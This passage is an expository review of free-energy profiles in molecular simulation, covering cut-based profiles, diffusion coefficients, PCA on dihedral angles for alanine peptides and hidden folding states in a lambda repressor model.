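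Only a low barrier separates the entropic state from the folded state, and the basins of the denatured state connect with one another mainly through the folded state. Presumably a chain that escapes from a trap into the entropic state usually folds before it finds another trap. A chain going from the helical basin to a one-hairpin trap would then typically fold and unfold on the way.

Even so, the population folds as a single exponential. Krivov and colleagues attribute this to the barriers between the unfolded basins and the folded state, which happen to have similar heights, so chains in different basins fold at similar rates. If they are right, a mutation that raised just one of these barriers could add a second, slower component to the decay. The four-node network folded as a single exponential because molecules switched between the unfolded shapes many times before folding, but that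 can't explain beta3s if its basins exchange mainly through the folded state.

### Time spent at a point and crossings of it

An ordinary (histogram) profile is F_H = −kT ln Z_H, where Z_H is the number of snapshots per unit of x. The cut profile is F_C = −kT ln Z_C, where Z_C is the number of crossings of x in each direction. This is half the number of pairs of consecutive snapshots that lie on opposite sides of x.

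By Frenkel's formula, replacing x with an increasing function y(x) shifts the histogram profile by kT ln |dy/dx|, raising it wherever the new axis is stretched. The cut profile keeps its height at every point under this change of scale, because two snapshots on opposite sides of x are also on opposite sides of y(x). Krivov and Karplus (2008), in *Diffusive reaction dynamics on invariant free energy profiles*, showed that one can therefore divide the configurations into basins independently of the scale.

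They also combined the two profiles to find out how fast the molecule moves along the axis at each point. A snapshot that lies a distance s to the left of x ends up on the right of it if the next jump is to the right and longer than s. Adding this up over all distances gives a number of crossings equal to the density Z_H times the average jump to the right, with jumps to the left counted as zero. For diffusion with coefficient D, the jumps during a saving interval Δt follow a bell curve with variance 2DΔt, and this average is √(DΔt/π). Hence

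Z_C = √(DΔt/π) · Z_H, or D = (π/Δt) · (Z_C/Z_H)².

The formula gives a separate diffusion coefficient for each x. As Banushkina and Krivov point out, it assumes that the jumps follow a bell curve and that the density and D change little over the length of a typical jump. This usually holds for short saving intervals, and near the tops of barriers and the bottoms of valleys.

In this invented example, a trajectory has two valleys and a barrier between them, each one unit wide along x. The coordinate y is the same as x except that it stretches the barrier to five units.

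| | Left valley | Barrier | Right valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | 8,000 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Crossings of the midpoint, each way | 800 | 40 | 800 |
| Snapshots per unit of x | 8,000 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Snapshots per unit of y | 8,000 | 80 | 8,000 |
| D along x, per saving interval | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| D along y, per saving interval | 0.031 | 0.79 | 0.031 |

The histogram along x gives a barrier of ln(8,000/400) = 3.0 kT, and the histogram along y gives ln(8,000/80) = 4.6 kT. The difference is ln 5 = 1.6 kT, which matches the formula. With the same number of attempts, the rate formula of transition state theory would give rates that differ by a factor of five for these two heights, although both histograms come from the same trajectory and neither axis hides a state. The cut profile gives ln(800/40) = 3.0 kT on both axes. The diffusion coefficient in the barrier region is 25 times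 larger along y, which exactly offsets the higher and wider barrier in the y histogram.

In this example D is the same everywhere along x, so the two profiles have the same shape. Krivov and Karplus call an axis the natural coordinate if its diffusion coefficient is one everywhere. One can rescale any other axis into the natural coordinate using the ratio Z_H/Z_C. The profile along the natural coordinate alone determines the kinetics if the motion is diffusive.

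### Correcting barriers for the scale of the axis

The same ambiguity affects ordinary chemical simulations, where researchers often measure a barrier from the bottom of the starting valley to the top of the profile. Dietschreit and colleagues tested this with a single particle that moves along a line between two identical valleys. When the profile is plotted against the particle's position x, the barrier is 4.53 kilojoules per mole from either side. When it is plotted against 1/(x + 5), which distinguishes the valleys just as well, the barrier is 2.50 from one side and 6.35 from the other at 300 kelvin. By symmetry, the particle crosses at the same rate in both directions, but rates calculated from these two heights would differ by a factor of almost five.

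The formula from Dietschreit and colleagues gives a barrier of 6.98 on both axes for a particle with the mass of a hydrogen atom, and counting crossings in a simulation gives 6.97. For a particle a hundred times heavier, the formula gives 12.73. The histogram is the same for both particles because mass doesn't affect how often a particle visits each position at equilibrium, so a barrier taken from the histogram alone can't reflect the heavier particle's slower crossing. The size of the error depends on the landscape. When Dietschreit and colleagues made the potential ten times as steep, the relative error of the simple estimate was much smaller.

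*Entropy and Energy Profiles of Chemical Reactions* (Dietschreit, Diestler and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, extends the correction from the top of the barrier to the whole axis. It defines the profile as the free energy of a molecule held at each value of the collective variable, and the resulting profile does not depend on the variable's scale.

Bal, Fukuhara and colleagues (2020), in *Free energy barriers from biased molecular dynamics simulations*, adjust the ordinary profile for how steeply the collective variable s changes as the atoms move. They average this steepness, |∇s|, over all configurations with the same s, and subtract kT times the logarithm of the average from the profile. In effect, this replaces probability per unit of s with probability per unit of distance that the atoms travel.

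Their simplest test is a pair of particles in a liquid that attract each other strongly and can bind or separate. One axis is the distance r between them, and the other is 1/(r + 0.25). The barrier to binding appeared to be 3.18 energy units along r and 6.38 along the other axis. The second axis squeezes the wide range of distances between separated particles into a short interval, which deepens the separated state's valley by about 5.1 units but lowers the top of the barrier by only 1.9. After the correction, which was applied along with a calculation that included the whole starting valley, the barriers were 3.44 and 3.41. The predicted binding rate was about 12% higher than the rate at which the particles crossed the barrier in a direct simulation.

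Most of those crossings did not lead to binding, however, because particles in the liquid jitter back and forth at the top of the barrier. When Bal and colleagues counted only the crossings that ended deep in the other valley, the rate fell to about a fifth of its previous value. The correction removes the arbitrary scale, but an accurate rate still requires an estimate of how often the system turns back. Bal and colleagues calculated this from the diffusion coefficient, the curvature of the barrier and a standard theory of diffusive crossing, and got nearly the same estimate on both axes.

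The correction also cannot separate configurations that the axis has merged. Bal and colleagues simulated a reaction in which ethene and butadiene join into a ring by forming two carbon–carbon bonds at once. With both bond lengths as axes, the corrected barrier was 47.2 kilocalories per mole. With only one, it was 29.0, because configurations outside the transition region can have the same bond length as those inside it. At the simulated temperature of 600 kelvin, the lower barrier would make the reaction about four million times too fast. The single bond length still gave nearly the right populations of starting materials and product, because the free-energy difference between them was nearly the same in both cases, −23.3 kilocalories per mole.

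Dietschreit and colleagues found the same pattern when they tilted the axis of a two-dimensional model away from the ideal direction. The free-energy difference between the valleys stayed accurate up to a tilt of about 45 degrees, but the activation free energy was already off by more than one kilocalorie per mole at 30 degrees and became negative beyond 50 degrees.

### One helix along five coordinates

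For proteins, the diffusion coefficient can matter as much as the profile. Hinczewski, von Hansen and colleagues (2010, *How the diffusivity profile reduces the arbitrariness of protein folding free energies*) simulated a 12-residue peptide for 1.1 microseconds in explicit water while it repeatedly formed and lost a helix. They projected the trajectory onto five collective variables. One of these, the average distance of the atoms from their positions in a perfect helix, gave a profile with two barriers and an intermediate state between them. Another, the average length of the helix's hydrogen bonds, gave a profile with no barrier. An experimenter who measured only one of these quantities could conclude that the peptide folds over a barrier or that it folds without one, depending on which quantity they measured.

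To find the diffusion coefficient, Hinczewski and colleagues measured how long the peptide takes to go from one value of a variable to another and back. Diffusion is slow where a small extra distance adds a lot of time to the round trip, after allowing for how rarely the peptide visits that region. When the variable was the distance from the perfect helix, the coefficient fell by a factor of ten around the intermediate state. They then stretched each axis until the coefficient was constant along it, and many of the differences between the profiles disappeared. The predicted folding times became similar too, but only within two groups of variables. The three variables that refer to the folded helix form one group. The radius of gyration and the distance between the chain's ends form the other, and they mix up states that the first three keep in order.

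The result also depends on the time over which one measures diffusion. When Hinczewski and colleagues estimated the diffusion coefficient from how far the peptide spread in 200 femtoseconds, it was about a hundred times too large, because at such short times the chain mostly jiggles in ways unrelated to folding. Estimates over intervals between 200 picoseconds and two nanoseconds agreed with the round-trip times, and the estimate at ten nanoseconds was too small. The ratio of the cut and histogram profiles also involves a saving interval, so it needs the same check.

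### Rare crossings and parallel routes

Like a disconnectivity graph built from a trajectory, a cut profile requires a long equilibrium simulation with many crossings. The counts are smallest at the top of a barrier, where they matter most. In the four-node network, the height of the main barrier is estimated from nine crossings. If these were independent, their number would be uncertain by about three and the barrier by about 0.3 kT. The true uncertainty is larger because crossings often come in bursts, as the molecule moves back and forth over the top. The method of Bal and colleagues also works with simulations in which an artificial force pushes the molecule over the barrier. Simply counting crossings doesn't work there, because the force changes their number.

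The profile also depends on having a good network. Banushkina and Krivov have found that networks work very well for peptides of up to 15 or 20 residues, which puts beta3s at the upper end. For larger molecules, they recommend optimizing an axis directly, because the snapshots are spread over too many shapes, especially near the barriers. Trugilho, Auer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nonparametric Determination of the Committor in Multimolecular Systems* for a model of many molecules clumping together, and diffusion along their axis reproduced the kinetics of the original simulation.

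An axis made of folding probabilities shows little about which parts of the molecule move. Two later studies of beta3s looked for more physically intuitive variables. Qi, Muff and colleagues (2010), in *Extracting physically intuitive reaction coordinates from transition networks of a beta-sheet miniprotein*, started from the peptide's transition networks. Kalgin, Caflisch and colleagues (2013), in *New Insights into the Folding of a β-Sheet Miniprotein*, described the same 20 microseconds of simulation with combinations of hydrogen-bond distances.

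Parallel routes are a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose a folded state exchanges 10 times with one trap and 20 times with another, and the traps never exchange directly. On a line, one trap has to come next to the folded state. If it is the one with 10 crossings, the cut beside the folded state counts all 30, so the barrier to that trap comes out too low by kT ln 3, or 1.1 kT. The other trap seems to lie behind it, although the molecule never takes that route. Beta3s resembles this arrangement because its unfolded basins connect mainly through the folded state. To work out which basins exchange with each other, Krivov and colleagues used the profiles to build a simplified network and added further analyses.

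## Short alanine chains: a smooth surface, a rugged one and a dispute over which is real

For beta3s, the good axis came from the transitions in the trajectory. Principal component analysis (PCA) builds its axes from coordinates the analyst chooses, without using the transitions, so the surface depends on that choice. In *Energy landscape of a small peptide revealed by dihedral angle principal component analysis* (2005), Mu, Nguyen and Stock analysed a 100-nanosecond simulation of penta-alanine, a chain of five alanine residues, in water. PCA on the positions of the atoms gave a smooth surface with one minimum, while PCA on the sines and cosines of the chain's twist angles gave a rugged surface with many.

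On the smooth surface the peptide seems to have a single, loose state, while on the rugged one it seems to hop between many distinct shapes. Mu and colleagues thought the rugged surface was real and attributed the smooth one to how PCA on positions handles rotation. Konrad Hinsen replied that the angle method might have produced the ruggedness. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Altis's thesis, for which Stock was an examiner, so it is not independent of the original claim.

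### How superposition mixes rotation with shape

A molecule in water drifts and tumbles, which changes the coordinates of its atoms even when its shape stays the same. The analyst has to remove this motion before applying PCA to positions. Subtracting the centre of mass from every snapshot takes care of the drift. To remove the tumbling, the analyst chooses one configuration as a reference and turns each snapshot until its atoms lie as close as possible to their places in the reference. The rotation R is the one that minimizes

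Σ mₙ |R rₙ − cₙ|²,

where atom n has mass mₙ, position rₙ in the snapshot and position cₙ in the reference.

This works for a fairly rigid molecule because every snapshot resembles the reference. A flexible molecule often looks very different from the reference, and the best fit is then a compromise that depends on the molecule's shape at that moment.

A simple example is two equal rods pinned together at their midpoints, like scissors lying flat on a table, with the ends of each rod marked. If one rod turns relative to the other, the best fit to the reference divides the turn equally between them. After a turn of 179 degrees, the first rod appears 89.5 degrees clockwise from its place in the reference. After 181 degrees, which is equivalent to 179 degrees the other way, it appears 89.5 degrees anticlockwise. The shape has changed by only two degrees, but the fitted snapshot has swung by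 almost half a turn. PCA would treat that swing as a very large motion of the molecule.

In a peptide, the twist angles fluctuate by tens of degrees within a single state, and a small twist near the middle of the chain moves the ends a long way. Where the fit is ambiguous, these fluctuations can appear as large rotations. The snapshots of one state then spread out and overlap with those of other states, which smooths the surface. Altis adds that the fit can make the motions of atoms look correlated when they are not.

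Choosing a different reference changed the surface of penta-alanine slightly but did not separate the peptide's conformations. The usual fitting formula assumes that all the atoms fluctuate independently and by the same amount, which is false for a chain. Altis also tried a maximum-likelihood fit, which drops this assumption, and got much the same smooth surface for 200 nanoseconds of simulated hepta-alanine, a chain of seven residues. The smoothness therefore does not come from that assumption or from the choice of one particular reference. The results fit the explanation that no single reference suits such a flexible chain, but they do not prove it.

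PCA on atomic positions did work for trialanine, which has one pair of inner twist angles. Altis used only the atoms around that pair and found three minima, with 47, 38 and 16% of the population. The angle method gave 45, 40 and 16% for the same three conformations. Atomic positions can reveal separate states when the molecule is small enough for the fit to be meaningful.

### Why the angles become sines and cosines

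Dihedral angles, which measure how far the chain is twisted around its bonds, avoid the fitting problem because they stay the same when the whole molecule turns. Each inner residue has two, φ and ψ, that largely determine the shape of the backbone, since bond lengths and the angles between neighbouring bonds vary little. In a helix, ψ is typically within 30 degrees of −60, and in an extended strand it is typically within 30 degrees of 140.

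But angles don't obey ordinary arithmetic. The angles 10° and 350° are only 20 degrees apart, yet subtracting one from the other gives 340, and their ordinary average is 180°, which points in exactly the wrong direction. PCA depends on averages and differences, so it can go wrong in the same way. Mu and colleagues therefore replaced each angle φ with two numbers,

x = cos φ and y = sin φ,

which give the position of a point on a circle of radius one. On the circle, 10° and 350° are close together. A molecule with N angles then has 2N coordinates, and PCA proceeds as usual.

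An analyst can also apply PCA directly to the angles after choosing where to cut each circle open. Altis cut each circle at the angle the peptide visited least, so that few snapshots lay near the cut. The resulting surfaces for penta-alanine and hepta-alanine looked similar to those from sines and cosines but were blurrier.

Either method can distort a map of a simulated five-carbon chain, which has two twist angles and seven states. PCA on the angles placed some neighbouring states at opposite edges of the plot, because the cut in the angles' range fell between them. Using sines and cosines kept these states together in the full four-dimensional space, but in some two-dimensional views of that space, states that were not neighbours overlapped.

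### Hinsen's objection

In a comment on the paper by Mu and colleagues, Hinsen (2006) argued that the ruggedness of penta-alanine's free-energy surface might be an artifact. The sine and cosine of an angle are not independent, because their squares always add up to one, and PCA ignores this constraint. According to Hinsen, this distorts the surface and can create false minima and barriers.

A freely rotating bond shows how such a barrier can arise. All values of its angle φ are equally likely, so the bond has no separate states. Suppose an analyst plots its free energy along x = cos φ, with ten equal bins between −1 and 1. The bin from 0.8 to 1 covers every angle within 36.9 degrees of zero, which is 20.5% of the circle. The bin from 0 to 0.2 covers only 6.4%. The profile therefore has a valley at each end and a barrier of ln(20.5/6.4) = 1.2 kT between them.

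This false barrier comes from the change of scale that Frenkel described. The cosine hardly changes near 0° and 180°, so a wide range of angles falls into the end bins. Running a longer simulation would not remove the barrier, but plotting x and y together would, because the snapshots then form an evenly populated ring.

Altis defends the method by arguing, correctly, that each angle corresponds to exactly one point on the circle, so the full set of 2N coordinates preserves every minimum. But a two-dimensional surface keeps only two combinations of those coordinates. In Altis's example, an angle has four equally preferred values, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. These produce four peaks around the circle but only two along x, because 45° and 315° have the same cosine, as do 135° and 225°. Discarding y can therefore hide real minima as well as create false ones.

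According to Altis, the reply to Hinsen was that the problem in the comment came from numerical artifacts of insufficient sampling. If so, Hinsen's example is not evidence against the method. The general warning that the method can create minima still stands, because the false barrier of the freely turning bond would remain with any amount of sampling. But this doesn't establish that the method created the minima of penta-alanine, and Hinsen claimed only that it might have.

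There are better reasons to think that these minima are real. Altis's surfaces made directly from the angles were also rugged, and since they involve no sines or cosines, neglecting the constraint between sine and cosine can't explain their ruggedness. Also, ψ has one preferred range for helices and another for extended strands, so a chain of several residues can combine these ranges in many ways, and each combination can be a minimum.

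Altis also traced the minima back to the twist angles of the snapshots in them. In a 300-nanosecond simulation of ten-residue deca-alanine, the angle method gave 15 states, each with a definite pattern of helical and extended residues. The state with the seven inner residues in a helix held 15% of the population, and the complete helix held 8%. The unfolded part of the surface also had well-defined states. PCA on atomic positions gave an almost featureless surface with essentially one minimum. Tracing minima back to angles would not by itself expose a false barrier, because the two false valleys of the freely turning bond also correspond to definite angles, near 0° and 180°. That requires checking whether the original angles avoid the region in between.

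### How many dimensions hepta-alanine needs

A surface may leave out some minima even when all the minima it shows are real. To find out how many components it takes to describe a peptide, Altis analysed 800 nanoseconds of hepta-alanine in water at 300 kelvin. The twist angles at the two ends were almost uncorrelated with the rest, so the analysis used only the ten angles of the five inner residues, each represented by its sine and cosine, for 20 variables in total.

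The first component accounted for 22% of the fluctuations, the next four for about 10% each, and each of the others for less than 4%. A surface on the first two components shows only about a third of the variation. The free energy had several minima along each of the first five components and a single minimum along the sixth. The first five changed more slowly, over about a nanosecond. Altis expected five dimensions to be enough, because motion along a component with one minimum is usually fluctuation within a state rather than movement between states.

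Altis shows that discarding such components is strictly harmless when they follow a bell curve. Otherwise, a single minimum is weaker evidence that a component can be safely discarded, because a profile along one component can merge two states. The fifth and sixth components of hepta-alanine were also weakly correlated. Altis therefore compared the states found in five dimensions with states defined directly from the angles.

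Altis looked for states in the five dimensions using k-means, which sorts snapshots into k groups. It starts with k random centres and assigns each snapshot to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its snapshots, and repeats both steps until no snapshot changes group. The result depends on the starting centres, so Altis typically ran it 200 times and kept the tightest grouping.

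The analyst has to choose k, the number of groups, and Altis chose 23. With fewer than about 20, too many groups contained widely different twist angles. With up to 23, every group was metastable, judging by the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. Beyond 23, the additional groups mostly split existing states into less stable pieces.

The direct division needed no PCA. Each of the five inner residues counted as helical if ψ was between −180 and 25 degrees and as extended otherwise, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Fourteen of the 23 groups correspond to one combination each. The other nine each contain two combinations that differ in a single residue, so the 23 groups account for all 32. The populations agree closely, as these examples show.

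| Inner residues | Share found in five dimensions | Share counted directly |
|---|---|---|
| All extended | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| Only the middle one helical | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| All helical | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| First helical, second either, others extended | 6.4% | 1.4% + 5.4% |

The merging in the last row comes from k-means. Altis could still separate the paired combinations by inspecting the five-dimensional data, but not with fewer than five components. This is good evidence that five components are enough to describe the populations of hepta-alanine, but weaker evidence about the barriers. Cutting ψ at 25 degrees would produce 32 combinations even if every bond turned freely, so evidence that the states are separate has to come from the two preferred ranges of ψ and from the peptide's motion.

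A Markov state model built from the 23 states gave consistent predictions only for lag times longer than several hundred picoseconds. The peptide stays in the least stable states for about 20 picoseconds and in the most stable ones for about 70, so it has usually left a state before its jumps become memoryless. Altis concludes that such a model is hardly appropriate for these states, but notes that a different choice of states might work better. A division into states can therefore give the right populations and still be too crude to predict the order of events.

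Altis also mapped the 23 states onto the plane that best preserved the distances between their centres, and added arrows for the frequent transitions. Most arrows joined neighbours, so the map was a fair guide to the kinetics. But a few states that lay close together hardly ever exchanged, because they differed in several residues. Without the arrows, a reader would have assumed they were closely related. Similarly, the surface on the first two components shows about 20 minima but doesn't show that some of them contain more than one state.

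Longer chains needed more dimensions. The number of components with several minima rose from two in trialanine to eight in deca-alanine. If this trend continues, a two-dimensional surface will describe longer alanine chains less well, even if the simulation is long enough to visit every state.

### Beyond alanine

Researchers outside Stock's group found the same contrast in Met-enkephalin, a five-residue peptide. Sicard and Senet (2012), in *Reconstructing the free-energy landscape of Met-enkephalin using dihedral Principal Component Analysis*, simulated it in water for 2.6 microseconds and obtained a rugged surface by applying PCA to the sines and cosines of its backbone angles. An earlier study by another group had applied PCA to atomic positions and found a single funnel with three shallow minima. The comparison is less direct than the one for penta-alanine because the two surfaces came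 from different simulations. It also cannot settle Hinsen's objection, since Sicard and Senet used the method Hinsen criticized.

Sampling is a less likely explanation for Sicard and Senet's result. When they calculated the first two components from only a tenth of the trajectory, the resulting plane had an overlap of 0.96 with the plane from the whole trajectory, where 1 means identical. With a hundredth, the overlap was 0.77. The first two components carried only 18% and 16% of the fluctuations. Five of the 16 components had more than one major basin, and Sicard and Senet concluded that all five were necessary to distinguish the peptide's states.

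The same problem occurs in small proteins. In *Relation between free energy landscapes of proteins and dynamics*, Maisuradze, Liwo and Scheraga (2010) simulated the B domain of staphylococcal protein A and the three-stranded WW domain of the protein FBP28, using a simplified model that treats groups of atoms as single units. They first plotted each trajectory's root-mean-square deviation, which measures how far a configuration is from a reference structure. Some trajectories had very similar plots, but PCA showed that their free-energy landscapes and folding pathways differed. Two quite different configurations can be equally far from the reference, so plotting only this distance over time can hide the difference between two pathways.

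Maisuradze and colleagues also found that the dimensionality of the landscape correlated with the size of the protein's fluctuations. A fixed rule such as "plot the first two components" is therefore unlikely to suit every protein, or even every trajectory of the same protein. They too found internal coordinates better than atomic positions for these small proteins.

Stock's group later returned to using the angles directly. Sittel, Filk and Stock (2017), in *Principal component analysis on a torus*, find the largest gap in each angle's values, cut the circle there and apply ordinary PCA. This is close to what Altis had tried, and it removes the constraint Hinsen objected to, because each angle remains a single number. *Torus Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2020) points out that the method relies on a substantial gap in the data. The angle of a freely turning bond has no such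 gap, so any cut would separate almost identical snapshots.

The sine and cosine version is still used. The manual of the simulation program GROMACS includes instructions for it under *Dihedral principal component analysis*, and *Confinement effects on protein stability in a freezing water environment* (2026) applies it to yeast frataxin, a protein with a disordered tail. The analysis leaves out the first 19 residues because their random motion would make the protein seem more variable than its folded part is. The angles don't change when the whole molecule tumbles, but the large motions of a loose tail could still dominate the first components.

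## A model of the lambda repressor: five states that look like two

The two surfaces of penta-alanine looked so different that at least one had to be misleading, but projection error is harder to notice when the usual surfaces look alike. Allen and colleagues found such a case in a simple model of the lambda repressor, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria. The model has five states, but the surface for each of two common collective variables showed only two, one folded and one unfolded.

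The simulation covers the part of the protein that forms a bundle of five helices. In experiments at 37 °C, this part folds in about 280 microseconds and seems to have only two states. The model represents each residue by a single particle. Two residues attract each other if they touch in the known folded structure, and otherwise they repel. Models of this kind, called structure-based or Gō models, fold quickly enough that one simulation can include many folding events.

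Allen and colleagues simulated the model for 30 microseconds at 323 kelvin, its melting temperature, at which it is folded about half the time. They saved a snapshot every 7.5 picoseconds, four million in all, and saw the protein fold more than 600 times. If the folding events were independent, they would determine the folding rate to within about 4%. The two halves of the trajectory also gave the same states and connections, with populations that differed by at most 10%. Sampling error is therefore small, so any misleading surface must come from the projection.

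### Two collective variables that disagree

The barrier is about 2 kT high along the root-mean-square deviation from the native structure and about 4 kT high along the fraction of native contacts. With equally frequent attempts to cross, these barriers would give rates that differ by a factor of seven. The native state is slightly more stable than the denatured state along the first coordinate, but less stable along the second.

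The disagreement about stability may come only from the scales of the two axes. Allen and colleagues put the folded and unfolded populations at 46% and 54%, a free-energy difference of only 0.14 kT. The denatured state is very broad along the distance axis, which makes its minimum shallower and probably explains why it looks less stable there. Hinczewski and colleagues showed with their helix that stretching part of an axis can move the deepest minimum from the folded to the unfolded state.

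A disagreement between two axes is therefore a reason not to read stabilities or barrier heights from either, but it does not prove that states are hidden. Sometimes it does point to a hidden state. Carter, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Folding Dynamics from Two-State to Downhill*, built a similar model from the crystal structure of a lambda repressor mutant. They calculated how weakening each residue's contacts in turn would change the separation between the folded and unfolded states, measured first by the fraction of native contacts and then by the distance from the native structure. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.88, which rose to 0.97 without residue 76. Weakening that residue's contacts moves part of the population from the native state to an intermediate, which affects the two variables differently.

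Finding the same number of valleys along different axes is also weak evidence that no states are hidden. Both of Allen and colleagues' profiles have two valleys, and so does the surface with both variables as axes. That surface hides the same three states as the profiles, though it looks more trustworthy because a barrier of about 4 kT clearly separates its valleys.

### Two native states and two intermediates

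To find the states without these variables, Allen and colleagues built a transition network and computed its cut-based profile. They divided the network at the minimum cut wherever the profile had a clear barrier, then repeated this on each part until no clear barriers remained. Parallel routes can make some barriers on such a profile too low, so they also built separate profiles between pairs of states.

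They call the result unprojected, but they grouped snapshots into nodes using principal components of the distances between selected pairs of atoms. Any states that those components merged would still be missing, so five is a minimum. The distances in this table are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

| State | Typical distance from the native structure | Helix 5 | Loop between helices 2 and 3 |
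|---|---|---|---|
| Native 1 | 2 Å | In place | Loose |
| Native 2 | 2 Å | In place | More ordered |
| Intermediate 1 | 4 Å | Detached | Loose |
| Intermediate 2 | 4 Å | Detached | More ordered |
| Denatured | 15 Å | Partly formed | Unfolded |

The highest barrier, about 5 kT, lies between the denatured state and the intermediates. A barrier of about 2 kT separates each intermediate from the native state with the same kind of loop. The barrier between the two native states is about 3 kT, and the barrier between the two intermediates is about 2.5 kT.

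The protein folds mainly by two parallel routes. On both, helices 1 to 4 come together before helix 5 attaches. The chain passes through intermediate 1 to native 1 if the loop is loose, and through intermediate 2 to native 2 if it is ordered. It can also go from an intermediate to the native state with the other kind of loop, but much more slowly.

The states can coexist because energy and entropy nearly balance. When helix 5 detaches, it loses its attractive contacts with the rest of the protein but can move more freely. The loose loop likewise has fewer contacts than the ordered one but is more flexible.

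### Why neither variable separates them

Both variables measure how closely the whole protein resembles its folded structure, so a change in a small part of the protein has little effect on them. The two native states differ mainly in residues 42 to 47. Allen and colleagues list six attractive contacts whose frequency differs by more than 20 percentage points between the two states. Residues 37 and 42, for example, are in contact 33% of the time in native 1 and 79% of the time in native 2. The six differences add up to only 1.8 contacts on average. In a model with 115 native contacts, like Carter and colleagues', that would change the fraction of native contacts by less than two percentage points.

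The distance from the native structure dilutes the difference in the same way. Suppose every residue in a chain of 80 is 2 Å from its native position, and six of them then move to 4 Å. The root-mean-square distance rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 Å, a change that fluctuations of the other 74 residues can easily hide.

Detaching helix 5 is a larger change. Twelve attractive contacts, all involving helix 5 or the loop before it, disappear or become much rarer, and the typical distance doubles. But the fluctuations within each state are large enough that the native states and intermediates still overlap on the two-dimensional surface. In Carter and colleagues' model, an intermediate with a slightly detached helix 5 is visible at a fraction of native contacts of about 0.7. This variable can therefore be used to detect this kind of intermediate in some models, though it gives little information about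 the loop.

A second axis would help more if it measured something else, such as the distance between helix 5 and the rest of the bundle. That would probably separate the intermediates from the native states. But before the analysis, a researcher would have had no particular reason to choose that distance.

### Removing an intermediate or a route

Allen and colleagues then altered the model to test whether the hidden states affected the speed of folding. In one variant, they strengthened the attraction between residue 73 and three residues in helix 5 to hold the helix in place. The intermediates disappeared as separate states, leaving two native states and the denatured state. In the other variant, they added attractions between two pairs of residues in the loop to favour its ordered form. The protein then folded only through intermediate 2 to native 2.

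Both variants folded more slowly. Allen and colleagues' rates correspond to these average times:

| Model | Step measured | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Denatured to intermediate | 25 nanoseconds |
| Clamped helix | Denatured to native | 83 nanoseconds |
| Single route | Denatured to intermediate | 43 nanoseconds |

The clamped variant takes about 2.2 times as long as the original model to go from the denatured state to a native state, which the original does with a time constant of 37 nanoseconds. The times in the table differ by a factor of 3.3 because they are for different steps. The single-route variant is 1.7 times slower than the original. Closing one of two equally fast routes should double the time, so this is roughly as expected.

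Allen and colleagues conclude that the intermediates and parallel routes are at least partly responsible for the original model's fast folding. The variants show that the states found in the network can be changed selectively, which is good evidence that they are not artifacts of the analysis. The evidence about folding speed is less clear. Strengthening helix 5's contacts should not make it harder for an unfolded chain to bring the other four helices together. But Allen and colleagues simulated each model at its own melting temperature, which was 327 kelvin for both variants, four degrees higher than for the original. Attractions have less effect relative to thermal motion at higher temperatures, so this difference may account for some of the slowdown. The single-route variant was also folded only 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the original.

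### One exponential from two routes

In the original model, the unfolded population decays as a single exponential, as it did for the two hairpins described earlier. Most of the hairpins' hidden states were unfolded, whereas here all the hidden states lie on the folded side of the main barrier. A chain that reaches them has already completed the slow step, and it then moves among the intermediates and native states too quickly to add a visible second component to the decay.

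The parallel routes don't show up either, because both start from the same denatured state and their rates add. If 20 of every thousand chains left by each route in a short interval, the unfolded population would decay just as fast as if 30 left by one route and 10 by the other. An experiment that measured only the unfolded population would therefore detect neither the intermediates nor the two routes.

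Even a poor collective variable can give the right folding rate if the analyst counts how often the protein folds. Krivov later analysed a trajectory of the same model that contained about 100 folding events, and obtained the same single-exponential distribution of folding times along four variables. Any variable that distinguishes folded from unfolded configurations well enough can detect these events.

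Predicting the rate from the profile is much harder. When Krivov treated folding as diffusion along the number of native contacts, the model predicted 1,200 folding events, twelve times the actual number. Using the distance between one pair of residues gave about 8,700. The distance between the two ends of the chain, which single-molecule experiments often measure, gave a profile with no barrier.

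Krivov then improved the variables automatically. Because merged configurations make folding look faster, the best variable should predict the longest folding time. The program repeatedly picked a random pair of residues, tried different settings for that pair and kept the one that lengthened the predicted time most. Starting from native contacts, this reduced the predicted number of events to 168, and the profile separated three basins that had overlapped. Starting from the single distance, it gave 154 events. The two improved variables have different mathematical forms but give main barriers of the same height and width, which suggests both are close to the best possible variable in that region.

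### What the model leaves out

Allen and colleagues' results are about methods of analysis and do not establish that the real lambda repressor has these five states. Structure-based models leave out attractions between residues that don't touch in the folded protein, so they cannot form misfolded traps held together by such contacts. Krivov describes the energy landscapes of these models as perfectly funnelled. This model still has states that the usual surfaces hide, so hidden states do not require a rugged landscape full of traps.

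Some of the model's properties resemble those of the real protein. Its denatured state has a radius of gyration of 20.5 Å, close to the 23 ± 2 Å measured for a mutant. But all five helices are partly present in the model's denatured state, whereas a mutant studied experimentally had helical structure only near the start of the chain. Allen and colleagues suspect that the extra helices are an artifact of the model.

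Independent evidence supports an intermediate with a loose helix 5. Carter and colleagues cite simulations by other groups in which this intermediate appears or helix 5 forms its contacts late. They also cite a prediction that this part of the chain has little tendency to form a helix, and crystal data that suggest it is unusually mobile. This evidence neither supports nor contradicts the split between two forms of the loop.

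*Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) simulates the lambda repressor in more detail and finds more than two major basins, using the same two collective variables as Allen and colleagues. So those variables don't always produce a two-state picture, even for this protein.

*Atomistic folding simulations of the five-helix bundle protein λ(6−85)* describes an all-atom model with explicit water that covers ten milliseconds. The model predicts decay with two exponentials, which the paper attributes to many basins separated by barriers of different heights. Carter and colleagues recount that Yang and Gruebele found a second, faster component in the folding of some mutants and interpreted it as chains sliding down from the top of a barrier that had almost vanished. Several basins with different exit rates can also produce two components, although a low barrier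 would be the natural explanation on a single axis.

### Three beta-sheets in one valley

Projection can merge states in a model with no built-in preference for a particular fold. Auer, Miller and colleagues (2007) simulated a chain of 24 identical residues as a flexible tube in *Importance of Metastable States in the Free Energy Landscapes of Polypeptide Chains*. The tube's thickness represents the space side chains occupy, and its parts can form hydrogen bonds and attract each other through hydrophobic forces. The chain folded and unfolded about 100 times, and its most stable folded shape was a helix.

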